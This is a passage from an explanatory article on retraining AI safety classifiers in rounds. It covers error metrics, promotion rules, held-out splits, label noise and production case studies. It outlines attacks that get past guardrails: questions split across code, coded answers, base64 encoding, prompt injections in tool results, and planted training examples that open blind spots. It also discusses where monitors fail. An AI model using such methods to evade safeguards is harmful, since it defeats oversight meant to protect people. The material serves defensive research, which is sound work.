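# Updating safety classifiers in rounds: when a new version should replace the old one

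## What a safety classifier does and why it is updated in rounds

A safety classifier is a model that reads the requests people send to an AI system, or the answers the system returns, and labels them harmful or harmless so that the operator can block the harmful ones. Many developers call it a guardrail. It is usually separate from the model it protects, so a developer can retrain it without changing that model.

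Attackers keep finding wordings that get past the classifier, so developers update it in rounds. In each round, they find out what the version in use (the incumbent) misses, label those cases, train a new version (the candidate) with them, and decide whether the candidate should replace the incumbent. Most of the difficulty is in this decision, because a candidate that stops more attacks may also block more people who meant no harm. The conditions a candidate has to meet are called the promotion rule, or gate, and the developer should set them before seeing any of the candidate's results.

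### From text to score to block

A developer can run the classifier on the request alone, the answer alone, or the whole exchange. At the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks, found in later tests at Anthropic, that could get past this pair. An attacker could split a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking program and tell the model to piece it together, so that the request classifier received only fragments. Or the attacker could have the model answer in a private code, calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer classifier received nothing that looked suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks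 each answer together with its request. Their first version cost about 50% more to run.

The classifier gives each text it reads a score, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. The system can block an answer in mid-sentence. Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier produced a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cut the answer off as soon as a score crossed the threshold.

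If the developer lowers the threshold, the same model catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. Raising it reduces both. An early prototype from Sharma and colleagues, set up to favour robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A comparison between two versions means little unless both thresholds are known, because a candidate can catch more attacks than the incumbent only because its threshold is lower.

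### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests, and already knows which are which.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful: 900 of 910, or 98.9%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

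$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

That comes to 94.2% here. The 9,990 harmless requests that went through play no part in it.

The names of these metrics vary between publications. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes the guardrail Uber runs on its customer-facing AI agents, calls the false-positive rate the "false-blocked rate" and reports a "false-approved rate", which is 100% minus recall.

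Attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result, can't be calculated from the table alone. A request can get past the classifier and still fail, because the protected model may refuse it or answer badly. If all 1,000 harmful requests were attacks, and the protected model refused 60 of the 100 that got through, the attack success rate would be 4% while the classifier's miss rate was 10%. Disguising a request can also make the model's answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues put the questions of GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, through two scatter-and-disguise attacks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. So a drop in attack success from one round to the next is evidence about the classifier only if the protected model stayed the same.

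### When harm is rare

In the test above, one request in eleven is harmful. In live traffic, the share can be much lower, such as one in 10,000. If the same classifier runs at the same threshold on ten million of these requests, there are still 1,000 harmful ones, and it still catches 900. But it also blocks 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,999, or about 11 for each harmful one it catches. Precision drops from 98.9% to 8.3% and F1 from 94% to 15%, although recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged.

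With $\pi$ for the share of requests that are harmful, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the general relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the ratio of harmless to harmful blocks depends much more on $F$ than on recall. Even perfect recall would leave ten harmless blocks for each harmful one. To reach a one-to-one ratio at 90% recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.009%.

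The same calculation applies to a candidate replacement. Suppose retraining raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. F1 on the 11,000-request test improves from 94.2% to 96.4%, but on the ten million live requests, the candidate catches 50 more harmful requests and blocks 9,999 more harmless ones, or about 200 for each additional harmful request caught. An operator might accept that trade-off to block requests about biological weapons, but almost certainly not to block rude language.

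Published precision figures therefore need a look at the test set behind them. Pal and colleagues report 96.3% precision for their best configuration, with 95.3% recall and a false-positive rate of 3.6%, on a benchmark where about half of the messages ought to be blocked. At one harmful request in 10,000, those rates would mean nearly 380 harmless blocks for each harmful request caught. (This is no forecast for Uber, whose guardrail also has to turn away off-topic requests, presumably much commoner than attacks, and whose false-positive rate in production Pal and colleagues put below 1%.)

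A developer cannot measure any of these rates directly from the live system, either. Harmful traffic that the classifier misses looks like ordinary passed traffic and does not change the number of blocks, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. Someone has to search for these misses and label them.

### The four steps of a round

1. Evaluate. The developer attacks the incumbent, samples its live traffic, and gathers suspected errors of both kinds: harmful text that went through and harmless text that it blocked. Some of these cases go straight into a held-out set, which stays out of training and out of every choice made during training. The rest are raw material for the candidate.
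2. Label. People, or a language model acting as a judge, compare each case with the written policy. Some suspected errors turn out to be correct decisions, which is why Pal and colleagues do not count a disagreement between judge and guardrail as an error until an independent reviewer has settled it. The held-out cases need labels just as much as the training cases do.
3. Train. The developer fits the candidate to the new examples, normally together with the old ones, and sets its threshold. One fixed model with one fixed threshold goes on to the last step.
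4. Promote. The developer runs the candidate and the incumbent on the held-out set and applies the promotion rule. If the candidate passes, it goes into use, and the next round of attacks targets it. If it fails, the incumbent stays and the developer goes back to the data or the training.

The third step does not have to involve training. Pal and colleagues mostly leave their classifier's weights unchanged and revise the written lists of permitted and forbidden intents it uses. Sandoval and Topcu retrain a small correcting layer on top of an existing classifier, and accept an update only if recall and wrongful blocking on held-out cases both stay within limits they set beforehand.

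Without the fourth step, the classifier would be retrained only on the harmful texts that got through. This raises the scores of texts that resemble the attacks, including some harmless ones. The people whom the new version wrongly blocks do not appear in a log of successful attacks, so the next round will not correct the mistake unless someone collects their cases separately. The retrained classifier may also have learned little more than the wording of those attacks, in which case it will do well on them and badly on the next batch.

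### An early version of the cycle, and what it cost

The best-known early example shows both the gain and the damage from updating in rounds. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) adapted an exercise in writing secure software to offensive language. They first trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid online workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. Dinan and colleagues collected 1,000 successful messages, added nine harmless chat messages for each one, and retrained the classifier on the Wikipedia comments and everything collected so far. The workers then attacked the new version. There were three such rounds with single messages, and in a fourth the workers attacked the third retrained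 version by continuing a conversation.

| | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' average score against it (out of 5) | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 (in conversation) |
| F1 on test attacks from rounds 1–3 | 0 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |
| Recall on Wikipedia comments | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Precision on Wikipedia comments | 85.3 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
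| F1 on Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

The rise in F1 from 0 to 67.6 overstates the improvement, because the original classifier was bound to score 0 on messages that workers had kept only if it missed them. A fairer comparison is with a classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained on the same number of offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. It scored 41.8 on the same test. The final version caught only half of the test attacks from the third round, even though some of its training data came from the same collection.

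The workers' scores are better evidence, because in every round they invented new attacks against the latest version. From the second round on, they also had to fool the original classifier, but that hardly explains the falling scores, because the original alone caught fewer than 1% of the messages.

When the workers could then use a conversation as context for their messages, their average score rose back to 2.89. Three rounds on single messages had not prepared the classifier for sentences that are harmful only in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but harmful as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. When Dinan and colleagues retrained the classifier on the new attacks, a version that could read the preceding dialogue reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for one that could not.

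The Wikipedia rows show that, for every 1,000 offensive comments in the test set, the final version caught about 45 more than the original did. It also wrongly flagged about 346 harmless comments, up from 141, so the false-positive rate rose to roughly two and a half times its original level. Such a worsening on harmless use from one version to the next is a benign regression. Dinan and colleagues considered the final version's performance on ordinary comments still reasonable, and for a research project perhaps it was. But their procedure had no way to reject a version, so each retrained classifier went into the next round no matter how many harmless comments it wrongly flagged. With a limit on lost precision, they could have questioned the update after the first round, when precision had already fallen by nearly seven points.

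Since then, automated attackers have taken over much of the work of the paid volunteers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is one example, though it hardens the protected models themselves rather than a separate classifier. Failures now also come from production traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this for the guardrail of the security company Sangfor. Some developers, including StackOne, retrain their classifiers on a schedule.

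## Collecting failures and setting some aside for testing

Developers can find the current classifier's errors by hiring people to attack it, training a model to attack it, reading about attacks, listening to customers or searching live traffic. Each source misses errors that another would find. How much anyone can trust the test results depends on how the developers then divide the cases between training and testing.

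### Red teams and customers

A red team is a group of people whom a developer asks to attack its own system. Its members work faster when they have inside knowledge of the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules. The testers could also see the classifier's scores, so they could tell whether a new wording had brought a blocked request closer to getting through. Their results show where the classifier is weak, but they are a poor guide to how long an outside attacker, who has none of this information, would take to get past it.

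Human testing is also slow. One reason OpenAI gives for automating the work is that people take a long time to design and run an exercise and can't produce as many or as varied attacks as training requires.

Customers mostly report harmless requests that the classifier blocked, since people who get a forbidden answer have no reason to complain. Even these errors are underreported, because many people will rephrase the request or give up rather than complain.

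### Published attacks and StackOne's weekly loop

New attacks also appear in papers, datasets and code repositories. The software company StackOne collects them for Defender, its open-source classifier for prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. *Closing the Loop* (Dingeto, 2026) describes the company's weekly routine. This is StackOne's own account, without published benchmark figures.

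An AI agent searches for new attack techniques. It must read a source before recording anything from it, and each record must include a concrete example. The system discards techniques that duplicate the training data, then tests each remaining example on several leading language models in a realistic setting, where a judge model decides whether the attack worked. It also runs each example through the current version of Defender.

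| | Defender flags it | Defender misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that fools a model | Already covered | Add to training as an attack |
| Attack that the models resist | Drop | Drop |
| Harmless text | Add to training as a hard negative | Nothing to correct |

A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one.

It is useful to check whether an attack fools a real model, because a classifier can have high recall and still add little protection if most of what it catches would have failed anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors on 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness. The protected model tended to answer the softly worded ones, and the monitors mostly missed the requests it would answer. StackOne's rule directs training towards the attacks for which the classifier is needed.

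But the rule depends on the models in use that week. An attack they all resist may work on the next model, so a developer should keep the dropped examples and try them again whenever the protected model changes. The rule is also wrong for building a test set. If the developer keeps only attacks that the incumbent missed, the incumbent will always score zero, as Dinan and colleagues' original classifier did. The developer has to draw the test cases from the batch before anyone filters it.

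In the run of 14 June 2026, Defender missed 7 of 104 examples. A week later it missed 31 of 54. The agent looks for difficult material and finds a different batch each week, so the increase does not mean that the classifier had become worse, and Dingeto warns against treating the counts as recall. All 54 examples from the second run went into the training update. StackOne still tests the retrained version on a suite of benchmarks and a fixed set of harmless texts, but Dingeto does not mention keeping back any of the new attacks to test it. A developer who copies this loop should set some of them aside for testing.

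### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. With GPT-Red, OpenAI tried to solve both problems through self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train against each other. The targets are language models, not safety classifiers.

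In each exercise, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making an agent upload private data, and may alter one thing the agent reads, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the target and revise them based on the results before it submits a final attack. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works. The target gets one if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task, so it can't earn rewards by refusing everything.

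When OpenAI trained the attacker against a single target, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many targets with different strengths rewarded it for finding each one's particular weakness. In a trial with nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Some of this advantage comes from being able to practice attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had no access to the target and much better when it did. OpenAI also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

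The company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (those that arrive in the conversation itself). But GPT-Red has had less practice with images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden content out of a model. That gap matters more for a safety classifier than the 0.05% figure, because most safety classifiers exist to stop jailbreaks.

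### Live traffic and a second detector

To find what the current classifier missed, a developer can run a second detector over the traffic it allowed. It matters more that the second detector makes different mistakes from the classifier than that it has high recall.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, of which the current classifier catches 900 and a second detector would catch 800. If their errors are independent, the second detector catches 80 of the 100 requests that the current classifier missed. If they tend to miss the same requests, both might catch the same 790, and the second detector would add only 10 new ones.

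The developer doesn't know that there were 1,000. Ecologists who count animals by catching them twice estimate the total as

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two catches and $m$ is the overlap. With independent errors the overlap is 720, and the estimate is correct: 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. With an overlap of 790 it is 911. The two detectors have found 910 between them, so the developer would conclude that one harmful request was still missing, when in fact there are 90.

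A detector that uses a different method may still make the same mistakes. One option that needs little extra compute is to read a signal of harm from the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 38 such readers on 15 models. The signal failed when a request used persuasive framing, and it caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did.

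Asking a general-purpose language model may work better. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about models from around 2025, found that specialised detectors sometimes caught almost nothing when an attack used a new technique, such as base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters. Language models asked whether the question was "harmful or not" did much better. They also answered many of the questions they had recognised as harmful, with Claude 3.7 answering up to 30% of them. Asking a model whether a conversation is harmful can therefore reveal failures that would be missed by only checking whether the model refuses to answer.

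According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Anthropic now has Claude assess each conversation immediately after it answers. Claude notes the reason for any concern, the type of harm, the priority and whether it refused. The user doesn't see the note, and the system flags conversations for later review without blocking them. On Claude Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

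The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harm that both miss. They could both miss a lot of harm in deliberate attacks, because the model that writes the assessment is the one the attacker has just fooled. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harm when users try to get around it.

Because harm is rare, flagging even 1% of harmless conversations creates a long review queue. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the system would flag about 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one, even if it found 78% of the harm. Reviewers can shorten the queue by starting with high-priority conversations in which Claude did not refuse and the blocking classifier did not intervene. The developer should still review a small random sample of everything else, since that is the only source that doesn't depend on a detector's judgement.

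These methods work only for traffic that the classifiers check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. An update process that took its cases from the classifiers' logs would have had none from these platforms, however many attacks they contained.

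### Why the division comes before training

A random split can hide whether a classifier recognises harm or only texts like those it trained on.

Suppose a developer collects 100 different attacks, writes each in ten versions, and puts a random 80% of the 1,000 texts into training. The retrained classifier catches 98% of new versions of attacks it has trained on, but only 40% of attacks that are new to it. The chance that all nine other versions of a test text also landed in the test set is less than one in a million, so nearly every test text has another version in training, and the classifier scores 98%. If the developer instead trains on all versions of 80 attacks and tests on the other 20 attacks, the classifier scores 40%, which is the rate it would achieve on new attacks after release.

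Far fewer paraphrases are enough to spoil the test. With $k$ versions of each attack and a share $p$ of the texts in training, the share of test texts with a relative in training is about $1-(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $p$ = 80%, this gives:

| Versions of each attack | Test texts with a relative in training | Measured recall | Recall on new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 86% | 40% |
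| 3 | 96% | 96% | 40% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 98% | 40% |

If the test set contains paraphrases of new attacks that only the candidate trained on, they inflate its score but not the incumbent's. The candidate then looks like a large improvement even if it has learned nothing except those texts.

The developer should group related cases first, assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set, and only then generate paraphrases or translations for training. If someone has used a case to choose training data or a threshold, moving it to the test set afterwards does not make it unseen.

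### Five ways to divide the data

At a minimum, the developer keeps paraphrases together, but can also keep larger groups together, depending on what the test is meant to predict. In the table below, an attack family is a group of attacks that use the same technique, even if their harmful requests differ.

| Division | What stays on one side | What the score predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
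| Random | Nothing | Performance on texts like those in training | Paraphrases end up on both sides |
| By harmful request | All attacks that ask for the same thing | Known techniques used for new purposes | Every technique is familiar |
| By attack family | All attacks that use the same technique | New techniques | Someone has to decide where one family ends |
| By source | All cases from one team, dataset or customer | Attacks by other people | Sources copy from one another |
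| By date | Everything found after a cut-off | The next round | Old attacks reappear, and each period differs |

A developer can combine the second and third. With ten techniques and 50 harmful requests, there are 500 possible attacks. If the developer holds out two techniques and ten requests, 320 attacks remain for training. Of the rest, 80 combine a known technique with a new request, 80 combine a new technique with a known request, and 20 combine a new technique with a new request. A classifier that does well on the first 80 and badly on the second 80 has overfit to the techniques it was trained on, which the developer needs to test for separately.

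Holding out a family of failures leaves a known weakness in the classifier. The developer can avoid this by training two versions, one without the family and one with all the data. Testing the first on the held-out family shows how well the training method copes with an unfamiliar technique, and the second is the candidate for release. Because this test evaluates the method and only indirectly the released version, the developer should repeat it with several families.

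Dividing by date comes closest to real use, where a classifier trained on past attacks has to detect later ones. It is also easy to do in a weekly loop, because the developer can score the latest version on each new batch before training on it. But the developer has to remove copies of older attacks from the batch first, and a low score one week may only mean that the new batch was harder.

OpenAI split its attack data for GPT-5.6 in several ways. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding, in which the model carries out software tasks with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, although errors in the labels and scoring sometimes made 100% impossible. With one grading mistake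 corrected, it also resisted every attack in a collection written by people. The held-out results look much worse than the 0.05% failure rate above, partly because these attacks arrive through tools and OpenAI selected some of them for their strength, but the 0.05% alone would still give too favourable an impression.

### Separate pools at Uber

Pal and colleagues describe how a developer can keep such divisions intact over many updates. They mostly edit written lists instead of retraining, but they still need the divisions because someone who edits a list after reading its errors can overfit to those errors as easily as a training algorithm can.

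The examples are split into four pools before anyone works on a change. The discovery pool is open for study. An automated tool groups the errors in it and proposes edits to a draft policy, but it can't alter labels or approve its own proposal. The other three pools are held out for testing. The "golden" pool contains clear cases that every version must get right, the adversarial pool contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the production pool comes from live traffic. A draft has to meet fixed thresholds on all three. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants of the same attack campaign always stay in the same pool.

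Their published benchmark shows why that last rule is needed. Of its 2,076 main messages, only 1,725 are distinct, and 582 come from templates that a program filled with different names, addresses and amounts. A random split would put many of these templates on both sides.

The same benchmark also shows how easily cases used to study failures can end up being used for testing. Pal and colleagues revised their list of permitted intents after inspecting the guardrail's errors, and the share of forbidden messages it let through fell from 9.9% to 4.7%. Because those errors came from the evaluation itself, this is weaker evidence than a result on cases they hadn't inspected. They report a separate held-out check of the gain in an appendix.

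### The test sets a loop needs

| Test set | What goes into it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Attacks that earlier versions could already stop | Retraining has undone earlier work |
| New attacks from known families | Fresh wordings and requests, with techniques that appear in training | The candidate has memorised texts |
| Families never trained on | Techniques that the developer kept out of training entirely | The candidate will fail against the next new technique |
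| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of real use | More people will be blocked for no reason |
| Hard negatives | Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones | The candidate reacts to a topic or a turn of phrase |
| Sealed set | A mixture of all the above, which nobody involved in training has seen | The developer has tuned the candidate to the other sets |

The sample of ordinary traffic has to include requests that the incumbent blocked as well as those it let through. If it contains only requests the incumbent let through, the incumbent cannot show any false positives, and every candidate looks worse.

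Ordinary traffic and hard negatives also need separate scores. Suppose a developer pools 9,000 ordinary requests with 1,000 hard negatives. The incumbent wrongly flags 9 ordinary requests and 50 hard negatives, and the candidate wrongly flags 27 and 30. The combined false-positive rate falls slightly, from 0.59% to 0.57%, but the rate on ordinary traffic triples. It also helps to vary how close the hard negatives are to the forbidden subject. A developer might test a biological weapons classifier on questions from school biology, college medicine and virology to see where the false alarms begin.

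The sets change between rounds. Once someone has studied a test case to correct an error, that case belongs in training, and a new one has to replace it. When the new version has learned to stop an attack, the developer adds fresh wordings of that attack to the set of old attacks. The developer removes a family of attacks from the "never trained on" set after deciding the weakness is too dangerous to leave open.

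The sealed set should go unused in most rounds, perhaps until a major release, because even a pass-or-fail result gives the developer something to tune towards, and a test set's scores become less reliable with reuse. Someone outside the training team should hold the set and return only the overall scores. If the developer reads the individual failures, the set is no longer sealed and needs replacing.

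### Planted examples

When a classifier is retrained on examples from public sources and user reports, attackers can supply some of those examples. Dingeto says they might plant examples that create a blind spot in the classifier or make it block harmless text.

To open a blind spot, an attacker needs the developer to label something harmful as harmless. They might publish a dataset of supposedly innocent messages that look like prompt injections and all contain the same unusual phrase, or complain repeatedly that the classifier has blocked such messages. If the developer adds these messages to the training data as hard negatives, the candidate may learn to classify messages containing the phrase as harmless. The attacker can then include the phrase in real attacks.

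To raise false positives, the attacker instead publishes working attacks that all contain a common business phrase, such as "please find the invoice attached". The labels are correct, but the candidate may learn to associate the phrase with attacks and start blocking ordinary email that contains it.

Dingeto relies on two defences. First, the two checks described above drop any planted attack that fools no model and turn harmless texts that Defender flags into hard negatives. Second, an operator decides whether to release the candidate after it is tested on a fixed set of harmless texts.

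These defences leave gaps. A working attack passes the first check, whatever phrase the attacker has added to it. The test on harmless texts reveals the damage only if some of them contain that phrase. The first check also does little against a blind spot, because a falsely labelled text that Defender flags becomes a hard negative, which is what the attacker wanted. A test of false positives can't detect a blind spot either, because a blind spot makes the classifier block less. StackOne's human reviews of sources and new training examples could catch a falsely labelled text, but they are optional, and most runs don't include them.

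A developer can close some of these gaps with the measures Pal and colleagues use to protect their data. They record where each example came from and limit how many can come from one source, so that a single person can't dominate a sample. They also have independent reviewers check disputed labels, which would matter most for hard negatives, because a false "harmless" label teaches the classifier to let attacks through. The limits should apply to the test sets too, because an attacker who gets mislabelled examples into those could make a good candidate fail or a bad one pass.

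Human reviewers may still overlook a phrase that looks innocent in each message. Before training, the developer can search every new batch for words that occur much more often under one label than the other. After training, they can insert those words into old attacks that the current version catches and harmless messages that it allows. If the insertions change the new version's verdicts, the developer should review the batch again, even if every label in it is correct.

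## Labelling failures and retraining, with one production guardrail followed over six rounds

A label records whether a text breaks the written policy. The hard part of writing that policy is separating harmful texts from harmless ones that look much the same. Ming and colleagues reproduce the gambling policy that Sangfor's security team wrote. Under it, a text is harmful if it helps or encourages someone to gamble, for example by coaching a betting system or explaining how to cheat undetected. Research, regulation and warnings are harmless even if they use the same vocabulary, so a policy that only named the topic would put a charity's warning in the same class as a betting guide.

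### Judge models and human reviewers

A developer with thousands of cases to label will usually have a judge model apply the policy and ask people to check part of its work. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) set out to measure how far such judges agree. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) scored each answer without seeing each other's scores, from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for complete, usable content. An attack counted as successful if the median score was 4 or higher.

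Because the same three models were also the targets, the log marks every case where a model judged its own answer. It also marks the three turns where the attacking model refused to write an attack. Counting those turns as resisted attacks would overstate the target's safety. The trial covered only 15 conversations, too few to estimate how often judges err in general.

Adding judges, like adding a second detector, helps little unless their mistakes differ. If each of three judges mislabels 10% of cases independently, the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If all three mislabel the same 10% because they misread the same clause of the policy, the majority is wrong in 10%, and nobody sends those cases for review because the judges agree. Reviewers therefore need a random sample of the unanimous labels as well as the disputed ones. They should see the text and the policy, but not the judges' votes or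 which version of the classifier flagged the text.

If two careful reviewers still disagree, the policy is probably ambiguous. The developer then has to amend it, relabel the older cases the change affects, and rescore the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent's and candidate's scores will reflect different policies.

A judge's scattered errors mostly make the classifier a little less accurate. Consistent errors do more damage because the classifier learns them. Suppose a judge labels 30% of anti-gambling warnings as harmful, and the classifier learns to copy it exactly. The classifier will block 30% of these warnings, but if the same judge also labels the test set, the measured false-positive rate on them will be zero. The test labels, at least, should come from a different source.

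### A few wrong labels in a harmless test set

Even a small share of wrong labels can distort a false-positive rate, because the true rate is so low. Suppose that 0.5% of a "harmless" test set is in truth harmful. A classifier with 90% recall correctly flags most of those texts, and the test counts each one as a false positive. With $\varepsilon$ for the share of wrong labels, $F$ for the true false-positive rate and $R$ for recall,

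$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon R$$

If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.0995% + 0.45%, or about 0.55%. More than four-fifths of the apparent false positives are harmful texts that the classifier correctly flagged.

| Version | Recall | True false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 90% | 0.10% | 0.55% |
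| Candidate A | 98% | 0.10% | 0.59% |
| Candidate B | 98% | 0.05% | 0.54% |
| Candidate C | 60% | 0.10% | 0.40% |

Candidate A catches more harm and blocks no more harmless texts, but it appears to do worse on harmless texts. Candidate B wrongly blocks half as many people, but the test barely shows the improvement. Candidate C seems the best of the four on harmless texts only because it misses so much harm.

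The repair takes little work. In a set of 10,000 texts, the incumbent flags about 55, and a reviewer who reads them will find that 45 are harmful. To compare two versions, the reviewer needs to read every text that either one flagged. The other 9,900 or so don't need relabelling, because the few harmful texts left among them hardly change the rate.

When harmless texts in a test set are wrongly labelled as attacks, they limit the recall a perfect classifier can score. If 3% of the "attacks" are harmless, a perfect classifier has a measured recall of 97%, and a developer who keeps retraining to close the gap is teaching the classifier to block harmless texts.

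### When cleaning the data removes the hard cases

A developer can also use the classifier to find wrong labels, by looking for examples where it disagrees with the label. But it disagrees with correct labels too, whenever it hasn't learned the example yet.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, built this kind of cleaning into the training of an image guardrail. After each round of training, GPT-4o looked at the guardrail's errors and extended the written policy if it lacked a category. Then four models voted on whether each training image fitted its label, and images with too low a score left the dataset. Three of the voters were general-purpose models and the fourth was the guardrail itself, whose weight grew with each round:

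$$\text{guardrail's weight} = w\sqrt{\text{epoch}}, \qquad \text{weight of each other model} = \frac{1 - w\sqrt{\text{epoch}}}{3}$$

The growing weight makes sense if the guardrail has become the most accurate of the four models, but it also makes the guardrail increasingly able to discard images it misclassifies. If $w$ were 0.3 and the threshold one half, the other three models could together outvote the guardrail and keep an image in the first two rounds. From the third round on, the guardrail would have 52% of the vote and could remove any image by itself.

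Removals peaked in the second round and fell below 1% by the fourth, at about the time accuracy levelled off. This would happen if either the wrong labels or the hard images had run out. Someone would have to look at a sample of the removed images to tell which, and Xu and colleagues report no such check.

Their accuracy figures don't settle the question. The guardrail scored 92% on a test set from the same collection as its training data and 71% on UnsafeBench, an outside benchmark. Its lead over GPT-4o was 8.6 points on the first and 1.1 on the second. This suggests it learned patterns specific to its own dataset. But it also scored 91% on a separate set the researchers labelled by hand, 15.5 points ahead of GPT-4o.

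The way they put the question to the voters may also matter, because a model that agrees with a suggested label might not have chosen that label itself. Each model saw a category's definition and had to say whether the image belonged to it. When Xu and colleagues first built the dataset, they kept only images for which four models all said yes. One of those four, InternVL2.5-26B, later had to choose a category for the test images without a suggestion and was right on 53%.

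When a classifier disagrees with a label, the developer should treat the example as a candidate for review. If reviewers read 200 removed examples and find 180 wrong labels, the cleaning works. If they find only 40, the cleaning discards four correctly labelled examples for each mislabelled one, and the classifier had the most to learn from those correctly labelled examples. The developer should never clean a test set this way, because removing the examples a version gets wrong will raise its score even if their labels were correct.

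### One round at Sangfor

Sangfor's update system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), instead keeps every new example that the incumbent gets wrong. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each conversation it gives a verdict, a category of harm and a reason. The starting version, v0, went into production on 30 March 2026 after training on about 200,000 records.

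A round starts when the security team confirms a new threat. This can be a new disguise for familiar requests, or a kind of harm that the guardrail never learned about. Disguises come from customers, exercises, papers and forums. To find new kinds of harm, the system also measures how far each conversation $x$ lies from the ten most similar training examples:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x' \in \text{nearest 10}} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x'))\bigr)$$

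Here $\phi$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A conversation counts as unusual if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples, scored the same way. About 1% of familiar conversations will also pass that threshold, so the system groups the unusual ones and alerts the security team only to groups of at least 30. The team decides whether a group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise. For each confirmed threat, the team writes a description, including where the harmful part ends, and attaches at least 30 examples.

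Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, the models extract the rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to ordinary requests from a pool of more than 100,000. Each rewritten request keeps its old label. Most of the harmless half is ordinary requests in the new disguise, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block all classical Chinese. Hard negatives make up 20–30% of the harmless half.

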